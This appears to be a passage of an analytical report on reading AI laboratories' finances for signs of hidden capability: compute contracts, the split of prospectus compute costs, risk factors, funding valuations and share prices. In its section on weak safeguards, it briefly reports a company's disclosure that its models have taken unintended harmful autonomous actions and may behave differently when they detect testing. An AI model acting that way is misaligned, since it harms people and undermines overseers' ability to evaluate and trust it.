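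Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026) reports the total of over $600 billion from the same draft. It is a weaker source than the prospectus itself, but its total fits the other figures. The $459 billion plus the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases, which are for equipment rather than cloud services, is about $620 billion. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) gives a total above $750 billion because it includes agreements that Anthropic was still negotiating.

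Anthropic's first public version of the prospectus, on 26 October, left the official total blank, so journalists added up the contracts it named. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) totaled contracts with seven suppliers at $637 billion. Tom's Hardware also included about $20 billion for AMD and $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $782 billion to $807 billion. The AMD contract has no fixed dollar commitment, and payments for the 2028–2031 chips depend on what suppliers deliver.

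The $518 billion came from an earlier draft. It was what Anthropic expected to spend over a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), which cites Reuters. About 80% of it, or $414 billion, was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Because the later totals have a different basis, an outsider can't subtract the $518 billion from one of them to find how much Anthropic ordered in between.

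| Published total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years |
| At least $518 billion | Spending expected over a decade, from an earlier draft |
| Over $600 billion | Cloud agreements and, probably, the Broadcom equipment leases |
| $782 billion to $807 billion | Every named deal, including maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases on 2 November |
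| $900.9 billion | The same total on 10 November |

Anthropic's official total of $895.4 billion includes contracts that the October version didn't describe, but leaves out some that journalists had counted. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments without fixed dollar commitments. These are probably payments for the AMD hardware and the later Google chips, whose estimated costs add up to almost the same amount.

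Part of the official total is also not firm. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. Excluding that amount reduces the official total to about $682 billion, while adding payments that have no fixed commitment raises the official total to more than $1 trillion. Both figures come from the same filing, so a headline total is hard to interpret without knowing what it includes.

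The payments also extend over almost two decades. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030. The $451.6 billion includes every kind of commitment and is only coincidentally close to the $450 billion of cloud agreements, which cover a longer period.

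### What the contracts can bound

Contracts and compute bills can show the maximum size of a secret training effort. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion in total on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so any secret training run in those six months must have cost less than that. At the high estimate's number of operations per dollar, the whole bill would pay for about 10²⁸ operations. The real maximum was lower because Anthropic was also serving customers and running many experiments.

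An outsider setting an upper limit should use the high assumptions. The low ones would give about 1.4 × 10²⁷, which a laboratory with cheaper chips or better software could exceed. Discounts and free capacity from an investor could also let a laboratory use more compute than its bill would normally buy.

The contracts also indicate roughly how much Anthropic's compute will grow. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. That is about $9.8 billion, or $39 billion at an annual rate. The $70.7 billion due over the following year is about 1.8 times as much, so Anthropic's compute should grow substantially unless deliveries slip or it cancels some orders. The comparison is approximate because a payment can fall due before or after the company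 records the expense.

Delivery dates support firmer conclusions. The Kentucky site can't have helped train any model finished before late 2027, and Microsoft's minimum commitment began only in November 2026. A rumour that Anthropic had used either for a secret model in summer 2026 would almost certainly be false.

This method works best for a laboratory that rents its compute. Google DeepMind can use its parent company's data centres and chips, so no outside supplier has to describe a contract for them. Outsiders may also learn of contracts late. On 8 November, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators in late September, according to Observer. Reuters could not verify the report. A laboratory could test a model internally and announce it in the about six weeks between the deal and the report.

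Nor does a limit on compute limit capability, since a laboratory with better methods can train a better model on the same chips.

### Whether a large order reveals a breakthrough

Some observers may treat a huge compute order as a sign that a laboratory's managers know about a breakthrough. Anthropic's record in early 2026 seems to fit this idea. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Its staff had early access to Mythos Preview during those months.

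Anthropic's compute commitments grew almost fivefold, but its sales grew about as fast. Its *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $47 billion in May. A company that bought compute in proportion to its sales would have made about the same commitments.

The dates also give little support to the breakthrough explanation. Anthropic agreed to the SpaceX deal in May, a month after announcing what Mythos Preview could do. It made a deal with Broadcom in March, during the six weeks of secrecy, that allows it to issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes to cover lease payments. But deals this large usually take months to negotiate, so the talks may well have started before the staff had the model.

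The stated purpose of the SpaceX capacity also suggests that it is for serving customers. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote in May that it was for inference, meaning running finished models, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). A company could say this to hide a training project, and chips bought to serve customers can later be used for research. But Anthropic says in its prospectus that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute, and its revenue growth makes that easy to believe.

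A laboratory may also order early because it fears a shortage. RTTNews reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor. A buyer in that position may order more than it expects to need, because suppliers might deliver late or favour their own AI teams. Its order would then exceed its own forecast of demand, even if it had no secret model.

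These explanations reduce the likelihood ratio. Suppose a laboratory with a hidden breakthrough has a 95% chance of placing a very large order, and one without it has an 85% chance because it needs chips for customers anyway. The ratio is about 1.12. An outsider who put the chance of a breakthrough at 10% should raise it to only about 11% after seeing the order.

An urgent purchase at a high price might seem more revealing of hidden capability. Anthropic made one in the third quarter of 2026, when it bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which its prospectus describes as significantly more expensive than comparable long-term capacity. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. If it had stayed at 48%, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less.

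That $1.7 billion could have paid for extra research or for the higher price of short-term compute. If the $5.0 billion of capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long-term contracts, the premium would explain the entire increase. To separate the two explanations, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic paid per chip and what it used the chips for. A similar rush to buy compute while sales were flat would be better evidence of an unusual research effort, because customer demand would be less likely to explain it.

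## What a laboratory's own prospectus shows

A prospectus gives a rough picture of how a laboratory uses its compute, because the company reports the cost of serving its customers separately from its other spending. A contract can show only how much compute the laboratory has bought. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, after a first confidential draft on 1 June and five private revisions, according to National Law Review. Anthropic amended it on 2 November, adding third-quarter results, and again on 10 November.

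Anthropic states on the opening pages of the prospectus that the information is incomplete and may change, and that the SEC has not passed judgement on its accuracy. The compute figures still deserve more trust than most of the text around them, because financial statements have to follow accounting rules that don't cover claims such as how much of the company's code an AI model writes.

### Compute left over after serving customers

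Tom's Hardware estimated how much Anthropic spent on compute for purposes other than serving paying customers and free users in the first half of 2026 by subtracting the cost of serving both groups from the company's total compute bill.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filed |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filed |
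| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Last row as a share of all compute | About 51% | About 66% | Calculated from the rows above |

The $5.93 billion is a minimum, because free access may have cost less than $0.64 billion. If it had cost nothing, $6.57 billion would be left, or 73% of the total.

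An outsider who wants to put an upper limit on the size of a secret training run needs the higher figure. The earlier limit for those six months was the whole compute bill. Subtracting the $2.38 billion cost of serving paying customers lowers it to about $6.6 billion, or roughly 7 × 10²⁷ operations on the same generous assumptions. The limit would be somewhat higher if part of that $2.38 billion paid for things other than compute, such as customer support.

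Between the two half-years, the remainder grew about fivefold, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. These figures seem to show the shift of compute from customers to internal use that Charnock and colleagues had identified as a sign of faster research. But Anthropic also needed much less compute for each dollar of sales. Its revenue rose 14-fold, far faster than its serving costs, which left more of its growing capacity for research.

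Anthropic was also short of compute for customers at the time. Each dollar it spent on serving them brought in $6.84 of revenue on average, so using chips for research probably meant giving up a lot of sales. Its managers evidently thought the research was worth more. They could easily have thought so without a breakthrough, because a laboratory that stops improving its models soon loses its customers. Anthropic said in a draft of the prospectus, described in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026), that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive.

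If releases overlap, Anthropic is normally developing a successor before customers have finished adopting the current model, and the remainder doesn't show how good that successor is.

### Three kinds of work in one total

Training a large model, running small experiments and letting staff use an unreleased model would all count towards the $5.93 billion. At invented prices, $2 billion would pay for one enormous training run, 2,000 experiments at $1 million each, or six months' use of a model by 5,000 employees at $400,000 each, and the accounts would look the same in all three cases.

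Some of the money also went to models that have since been released. For example, thezvi reported in *AI #172* that Claude Fable 5 came out in June. An outsider looking for a hidden model would first have to subtract the cost of developing the public ones. Half-year totals also don't show when the money was spent, so a training run that ended in January looks the same as one that began in June.

Dividing the remainder into training and inference would help less than one might expect. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, points out that a lot of AI research now runs on inference. Models write software, design experiments, produce training data and analyse results. An engineer's use of a model for this work would add to the inference bill whether the model was public or secret.

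Anthropic has measured at least some of the missing detail. In a blog post cited by The Indian Express, it said that safety work took 6% of its AI research compute during a sample week in July, and 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research. To calculate the second percentage, Anthropic must have known how much compute AI-driven research used, but an outsider can't work out that amount from the two percentages.

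These figures would make the remainder much more useful:

| Missing figure | What an outsider could then tell apart |
|---|---|
| Compute used by the largest training run | One big run and many small experiments |
| Internal inference, divided by model | Staff use of public and unreleased models |
| Research compute for each month | Steady growth and a sudden change after an internal launch |
| Chip-hours as well as dollars | More computation and more expensive computation |
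| The rule for dividing the cost of shared chips | A real shift to research and a change in bookkeeping |

### How bookkeeping can change the estimate

The last figure in the table matters because Anthropic manages its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides to split them among training, research and customers.

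Suppose Anthropic kept 10% of its capacity idle in case customer demand surged, at a cost of about $0.9 billion. It could count that as a cost of research or of serving customers. Switching from research to serving would reduce the remainder from $5.93 billion to $5.03 billion, or from 66% of the total to 56%, without any change in how the chips were used. A company about to sell shares has a reason to count idle capacity as research, because that makes serving customers look more profitable. In this example, Anthropic would keep 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs if it counted the idle capacity as research, and 80 cents if it counted it as serving.

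The type of lease can also affect the total. Under US accounting rules, a company records all the rent on an *operating lease* as an operating cost, but records the interest on a *finance lease* separately from the cost of using the equipment. If that interest appears elsewhere in the accounts, the same chips seem cheaper. Anthropic's table of obligations includes both types, and National Law Review found that the company changed the table's categories between its first confidential draft and the public filing.

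The third quarter shows how uncertain the estimate can become. Anthropic's compute bill for those three months was larger than its bill for the previous six months combined, at about $9.86 billion going by the nine-month total in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

If serving customers and free users took the same share of the quarter's compute total as before, about $6.5 billion was left for research and internal use. But serving them may instead have cost about $1.5 billion, as in an average quarter of the first half, plus all $5.0 billion of the expensive short-term capacity. The same total would then leave only about $3.4 billion, and it doesn't show which estimate is right.

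### Using AI to build AI

Anthropic also writes directly about its research. These statements include facts about the past, plans, and warnings about what might happen, and an outsider should treat each kind differently.

In September, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) adds that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures measure how much code the company produces, but don't show how useful the code is or whether a public or an unreleased version of Claude wrote it.

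A better measure of research progress appeared in November, outside the prospectus. METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic, found that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional reports this finding along with critics' objections that Anthropic's redactions left the public report with too little evidence, or that the company's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

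The second objection is that AI's own contribution might be small if most of the faster progress came from buying more compute. METR was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but Hyperdimensional replies that inference compute has grown enormously too. The accounts show that spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but they can't settle the question because that figure combines training and inference compute.

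Anthropic's plans are more ambitious than its record so far. TheZvi reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The plan indicates where the research money is meant to go, but a company could write such a plan years before it had a model able to carry it out.

The most informative warning is in an amended version of the prospectus, where Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That definition is a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing dangerous capabilities. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic had not identified any current model as past the threshold and was still evaluating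 the data.

That statement could be true even if a model had already passed the threshold, as long as its evaluation was unfinished. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration promptly in the past, so the fact that it has not identified one so far is weaker evidence that none has occurred.

Suppose a laboratory close to such a threshold would include the warning 90% of the time, and cautious lawyers would include it 50% of the time even if the laboratory were not close. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, so an outsider who initially saw a 10% chance that the laboratory was close should raise that estimate to about 17%. A general warning that AI could become dangerous deserves much less weight, because almost any frontier laboratory would include one.

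An outsider can learn more by checking when a warning first appeared. A company must publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before its *roadshow*, the meetings where it presents the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A warning that first appeared in November might reflect something Anthropic learned in October, whereas one already in the June draft can't. However, National Law Review cautions that companies also change their filings in response to SEC questions or because managers make different choices about disclosure.

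### Weak safeguards and restricted models

Anthropic warns that AI-assisted research could speed up development beyond the company's ability to develop, test and apply safeguards. This describes a possibility and is not an admission that the company has already lost control of a model.

Parts of the risk section describe actual events. Anthropic opens the first risk factor by saying that its models "have in the past behaved" in unintended or autonomous ways, including harmful actions that nobody had directed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) notes that the company cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. Those incidents are better evidence of what its models can do than statements about what AI might do one day.

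In the draft prospectus, Anthropic also warns that it may miss some of its models' capabilities. Some may emerge unexpectedly during training and become apparent only after release, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Financial evidence can't reveal a capability that the company's managers have missed.

On misuse, Anthropic describes guardrails and "trusted access programs", which restrict who can use a model or some of its abilities. On 9 November, for instance, it released two versions of the same underlying model and offered one, Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations, according to Observer. An investor would learn much more from a decision to keep a finished model entirely inside the company, but can't infer such a decision from a general description of access rules.

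Anthropic says it doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it may update its policy to preserve human control. Because of the word "safely", the first statement could mean either that Claude isn't capable of that work or that it is capable but not trustworthy enough to do it alone. In the second case, Claude would have a remarkable hidden capability.

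TheZvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

### Candour, legal protection or promotion

Mint counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages. Readers have disagreed about why Anthropic wrote so much about danger, and the reason affects how much an outsider can learn from the risk factors.

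The New York Times' *A Human Reads the Anthropic I.P.O. Filing* (2026) calls the prospectus "unparalleled in its willingness to discuss existential risk" and treats this as honesty. Some unflattering details support that view. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and it admits that it sometimes failed to notice its own acceleration. But The Indian Express reports that the draft didn't disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, which would show how seriously it took its own warnings.

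The risk section also helps protect the company legally, because investors who lose money will find it harder to claim that the company misled them if it had warned them of exactly what went wrong. Lawyers therefore have reason to list remote dangers alongside likely ones. TheZvi describes prospectuses like this one as mostly repetitive boilerplate, with some parts that matter. An outsider can learn little about Anthropic in particular from warnings that its lawyers would have written for any AI company.

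Warnings can also work as advertising, since a technology that might escape human control sounds powerful enough to make a lot of money. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* describes a mix of "promise and peril". In the prospectus, Anthropic effectively suggests a market worth $40 trillion, based on the economic value of all knowledge work in 2025. SpaceX claimed $28.5 trillion in its own prospectus a few months earlier. These figures describe markets the companies hope for, and either company could publish such a figure without having a secret model.

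TheZvi disagrees with all of this and thinks Anthropic plays down the danger. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats making AI do what people intend as a fairly ordinary problem, so that it can sound like a normal company. He and *The New York Times* may be using different standards, since the prospectus is alarming compared with those of most companies but mild compared with the public call in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development.

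Anthropic probably had different reasons for including different sentences, so an outsider does better to judge each one separately. The most useful sentences are specific, can later be proved wrong, and don't help sell shares. The admission about missed acceleration meets at least two of these tests. The statement that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is neither specific nor new, and Anthropic would probably have included it regardless of what its best internal model could do.

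### OpenAI's unpublished filing

Outsiders can't yet do the same for OpenAI, which filed confidentially in June. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) says OpenAI could list as early as 2027.

Until OpenAI publishes its prospectus, outsiders can't see from any filing how its compute costs are split between serving customers and everything else. They rely on figures that unnamed sources give to reporters, which tend to be about sales. If the listing goes ahead, OpenAI will also have to publish its earlier drafts. Anyone could then compare what it told the SEC privately, from June 2026 onwards, with what the public knew about its models at the time.

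## Private funding rounds and sales of existing shares

Until OpenAI publishes its accounts, its most visible financial figure is the valuation from its latest funding round. The investors who agreed to that valuation may have seen unreleased models, but a round's valuation also depends on the deal's terms, sales forecasts and, often, the investors' own business with the lab.

### How a round sets a price

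In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to a small group of investors. One or more lead investors negotiate the price, and the others usually accept it. The *post-money valuation* applies that price to the whole company:

post-money valuation = price of one new share × total number of shares, including the new ones

On 28 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Investors agreed on a price for some new shares, and the valuation is based on the assumption that every other share was worth the same, although nobody offered to buy the whole company for $965 billion.

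Large investors normally sign a confidentiality agreement and examine a laboratory's accounts, forecasts and contracts before they commit. The laboratory may also show them an unreleased model. It chooses what to show and to whom, and a presentation to investors is partly a sales pitch. An outsider can't tell from the price alone whether an unreleased model or a sales forecast persuaded the investors.

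Anthropic's May round and the one before it are poor evidence about Mythos Preview because neither was announced during the six weeks of secrecy. Anthropic (2026) announced the earlier round, at a $380 billion valuation, on 12 February, 12 days before its staff received the model. The May round came seven weeks after the company had described the model publicly, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic promised a wide release of a Mythos model when it announced that round.

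### Why the headline can overstate an ordinary share

Investors in a round usually buy *preferred shares*, which come with rights that employees' ordinary shares lack. The most important is the *liquidation preference*. If someone buys the company cheaply, preferred investors can take their original money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a company, giving it a headline valuation of $1 billion. The company is equally likely to be worth $1 billion or to sell for $200 million. The investor's stake is worth $100 million in the first case, and in the second the investor still gets $100 million by using its liquidation preference. The price is therefore reasonable for this investor, although the company is worth only $600 million on average.

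For Anthropic, this effect was probably small. Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists the terms of each round. The May investors' preference let them reclaim what they had paid but no more. Forge counts about $118 billion of funding in total, and all the preferences rank equally, so in a sale the May investors would have recovered their money even if Anthropic's value had fallen by almost seven-eighths. But investors usually give up the preference when a company lists its shares, and in May a listing was much more likely than a sale at a low price.

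Forge's figures also show that investors spent only $59.5 billion of the $65 billion on shares at the headline price of $589.01 ($58.90 after Anthropic later split each share into ten). They spent the other $5.5 billion on shares priced at $50.48 and $20.93 before the split. These lower-priced shares made up 62% of all shares sold in the round and would have cost about $96 billion at the headline price.

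Forge doesn't explain the low prices, but they seem to come from *convertible notes*, which are loans that turn into shares on terms agreed earlier. The $50.48 price is exactly 10% below the $56.09 that investors paid in March 2025, and a 10% discount is common for such notes. If the shares did come from notes, those buyers decided to invest long before anyone at Anthropic used Mythos Preview. Anthropic also says that $15 billion of the round came from earlier commitments by cloud companies, so at most about $50 billion reflects a new judgement made in May.

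Convertible notes also distorted Anthropic's accounts. As its shares became more valuable, the company had to record the increase in what it owed noteholders as a loss. TheZvi notes that such changes accounted for about $72 billion of a net loss of more than $80 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The loss was therefore not a sign of an enormous secret project, though someone who saw only that figure might suspect one.

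Some investors get part of their money back through sales to the company they invest in. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). If Microsoft made a 20% profit on those sales, it would earn $6 billion, more than it agreed to invest. It could then afford to overpay for the shares, so the valuation it accepted, about $350 billion, is weaker evidence of what it thought Anthropic was worth.

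### Dividing up the $965 billion

An outsider might try to isolate the value of hidden capability by subtracting everything that ordinary business explains:

remainder = valuation − value explained by present revenue and expected growth

Anthropic's run rate in May was $47 billion. Suppose investors expected the company to be worth eight times its run rate in three years and wanted a return of 15% a year for the risk. Ignoring any new shares, the explained value is

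$47 billion × (1 + growth)³ × 8 ÷ 1.15³

The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate.

| Growth per year | Run rate after three years | Explained value | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $47 billion | $247 billion | $718 billion |
| 30% | $103 billion | $543 billion | $422 billion |
| 40% | $129 billion | $678 billion | $287 billion |
| 50% | $159 billion | $834 billion | $131 billion |
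| 60% | $193 billion | $1,013 billion | −$48 billion |
| 70% | $231 billion | $1,215 billion | −$250 billion |

An outsider who assumes 50% growth cannot explain $131 billion of the valuation and might attribute it to a secret model, but growth of about 57% would explain the full valuation. A secret worth $50 billion, the size used earlier to test share prices, would have the same effect on the valuation as raising expected growth from 57% to 60%, and nobody can forecast the growth of a company like this that precisely.

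Investors in May didn't need secret information to expect 57% growth, because Anthropic's run rate had already more than quadrupled since the end of 2025. It reached $81 billion by 31 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), a rise of 72% in under six months.

The other assumptions matter just as much. With growth of 50%, valuing the future company at ten times its run rate instead of eight turns the $131 billion remainder into a shortfall of $78 billion. If the multiple stayed at eight but investors wanted a return of only 10% a year, the remainder would be $12 billion.

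Even a correct calculation wouldn't isolate hidden capability, because any forecast of rapid growth already assumes better models. If the May investors had seen something extraordinary, they would probably have raised their sales forecasts. An outsider would then treat its value as explained by those forecasts, so there could be hidden capability even if the calculation left no remainder.

A simpler check is to see whether the valuation rose faster than sales.

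| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Run rate | Valuation ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | $380 billion | About $17 billion | About 23 |
| 28 May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| 18 November, offering price | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 18.5 |
| 19 November, first close | $1.75 trillion | $81 billion | 21.6 |

The February run rate is an estimate that assumes steady monthly growth from the $10 billion Fortune gives for the end of 2025. On that estimate, Anthropic became slightly cheaper relative to its sales between February and May, when it first used and then announced Mythos Preview. The ratio of valuation to sales often falls as a company grows, which could mask some of the model's value. But sales alone can explain these figures.

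### Safe Superintelligence

If a laboratory has no revenue, its entire valuation must rest on something else. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that two years later SSI still had no product or revenue but was valued at $32 billion.

Investors valued SSI at $5 billion in September 2024. Within months they were investing about $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. The company then had about 20 employees. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a metal enclosure that blocked signals. Sutskever had told associates only that he had found a "different mountain to climb" and that it showed early signs of promise.

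The *Journal* said Sutskever was the main reason investors were paying so much. James Cham, a venture capitalist whose firm had not invested, said everyone was curious about "exactly what the insight is" and called SSI "super-high risk".

Investors who valued SSI at $32 billion could have been paying for a 1% chance of a $3.2 trillion company or a 10% chance of a $320 billion one. The sixfold rise in SSI's valuation may mean that investors saw promising results, or that they had become keener to back famous researchers.

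Nvidia's July 2026 investment in SSI is better evidence, because Nvidia wrote that it entered the partnership "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Neither company disclosed the amount, but SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it was multiple billions of dollars. SSI had previously raised over $3 billion, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. A month after the deal, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total at $7 billion. If both totals are right, Nvidia may have invested up to about $4 billion.

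Nvidia had more expertise than most investors and apparently saw the research, so its decision to invest deserves more weight than a rise in the valuation. But it sells the computers that SSI will use, and it has invested in dozens of AI companies. Suppose Nvidia would invest 80% of the time if the research were a breakthrough and 50% of the time if it were merely plausible. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, which raises a 10% estimated chance of a breakthrough to about 15%.

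SSI's own explanation also suggests that any hidden progress was a promising result from small experiments, not a finished frontier model. The company said "our research is worth scaling" and that the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year. Globes reported in August that SSI might soon unveil a product, but at the time of the investment the company was still describing what more compute would let it do.

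### Payments that depend on capability

A contract can make money depend directly on what an AI system can do. The best-known example was Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft began investing in 2019 in return for rights to OpenAI's technology, but those rights excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when the company had built it. *The Information* later reported that the two companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as OpenAI systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit.

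In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a claim, but Microsoft would retain its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if they included AGI. In April 2026, the companies agreed that the revenue payments would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, which removed much of the AGI clause's remaining financial effect.

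An outsider could have learned different things from a triggered clause, depending on the version. Under the original terms, a declaration of AGI alone would have been weak evidence, because OpenAI could gain by declaring early and ending Microsoft's access to its newest technology. Verification by the panel would have been much stronger evidence, since its members would presumably have examined the system and had less to gain. If the test was profit, a trigger would have shown that OpenAI expected to make a lot of money, which it might do with a popular product no better than its competitors'.

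OpenAI's board would have known first, followed by Microsoft and the panel. The public might have found out only if one of the companies announced it or Microsoft thought the effect was large enough to report to its shareholders. Very little can be inferred from an untriggered clause, because a laboratory can be far ahead of anything public and still be well short of AGI.

The revisions are ambiguous too. Companies might weaken such a clause because they think AGI is close and want to avoid a fight over it, or because future shareholders would dislike a contract that could change suddenly when a board or panel makes a decision.

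Other payments depend on milestones that are easier to check. In September 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". The plan was for ten gigawatts of data centres, so an even split would mean $10 billion per gigawatt. A payment would show only that OpenAI had installed the equipment. The Insider cites an April 2026 *Financial Times* report that the companies had substantially reduced the deal.

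A payment tied to a model's performance would be much stronger evidence. Suppose an investor must pay a laboratory $1 billion once an unreleased model passes a difficult test, and an outsider sees the money arrive. If the payment is 90% likely when the laboratory has the capability and 2% likely when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 45, and an outsider who thought there was a 10% chance that the laboratory had the capability would raise that estimate to 83%. But the outsider would have to know about both the payment and the test, which the parties would normally keep confidential.

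### Buying shares from employees and early investors

In a *secondary sale*, an employee or early investor sells existing shares, and the company receives no money. Private companies often organise these sales through a *tender offer*, in which approved buyers offer employees a fixed price during a short period. Because the sellers work at the laboratory, a tender offer may give some evidence of what insiders think their shares are worth.

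A tender offer can reuse the price of an earlier funding round, as Anthropic's did in April 2026. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that employees sold shares at $25.91 each, adjusted for the later split, the same price as in the February round. The sellers included the chief executive, Dario Amodei. In May, new investors paid $58.90 a share, 127% more.

The tender price was out of date, so someone who read it as the insiders' valuation would have concluded that nothing important had happened since February. People also sell shares to buy houses, pay tax or give to charity, so an employee who knows of a major advance may still sell some at a low price.

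Protos collected the later prices in the table, apart from the two from the public offering. They are all adjusted for the split.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|
| February | $25.91 | Funding round |
| April | $25.91 | Tender offer |
| May | $58.90 | Funding round |
| After 30 June | About $64 | Value given to new employee share awards |
| 30 September | About $71.43 | Board's estimate |
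| 9 October | $85.10 | Nasdaq Private Market, a trading platform |
| Late October | About $90.80 | Notice, a data provider |
| 18 November | $83.00 | Public offering |
| 19 November | $97.17 | First day's closing price |

Protos calculated the September figure from a footnote in the prospectus. Anthropic recorded a cost of $2 billion for about 28 million shares it gave to charity to match employees' donations, which works out to $71.43 a share. Because both numbers are rounded, the true price could be from $69.52 to $73.35.

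The board could find out about any unreleased model, so this should be the best-informed estimate in the table, but it was 16% lower than the price outsiders quoted nine days later. The board had applied a discount because the shares were hard to sell, and an outsider who doesn't know the size of that discount can't use the board's figure to infer what the board knew.

Shares in a private laboratory are hard to buy outside sales run by the company. The company can usually refuse a transfer or buy the shares itself on the same terms. Trades are therefore rare, and a quoted price may reflect a few small deals or only what sellers hope to get. Betting against a private company is also hard, so optimists influence the price more than pessimists do.

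Many investors instead buy part of a *special-purpose vehicle*, a company set up only to hold another company's shares. The organiser charges fees, and the vehicle may own part of another vehicle that charges its own fees. With a 5% fee, a buyer would pay $89.36 for a share whose seller received $85.10. The fee alone would create a difference three-quarters as large as the gap between the two October prices, without any news about Anthropic.

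Data errors can be even larger. Protos found that Notice was showing Anthropic's price as $908, a tenfold difference from the other October quote, because it hadn't adjusted for the split.

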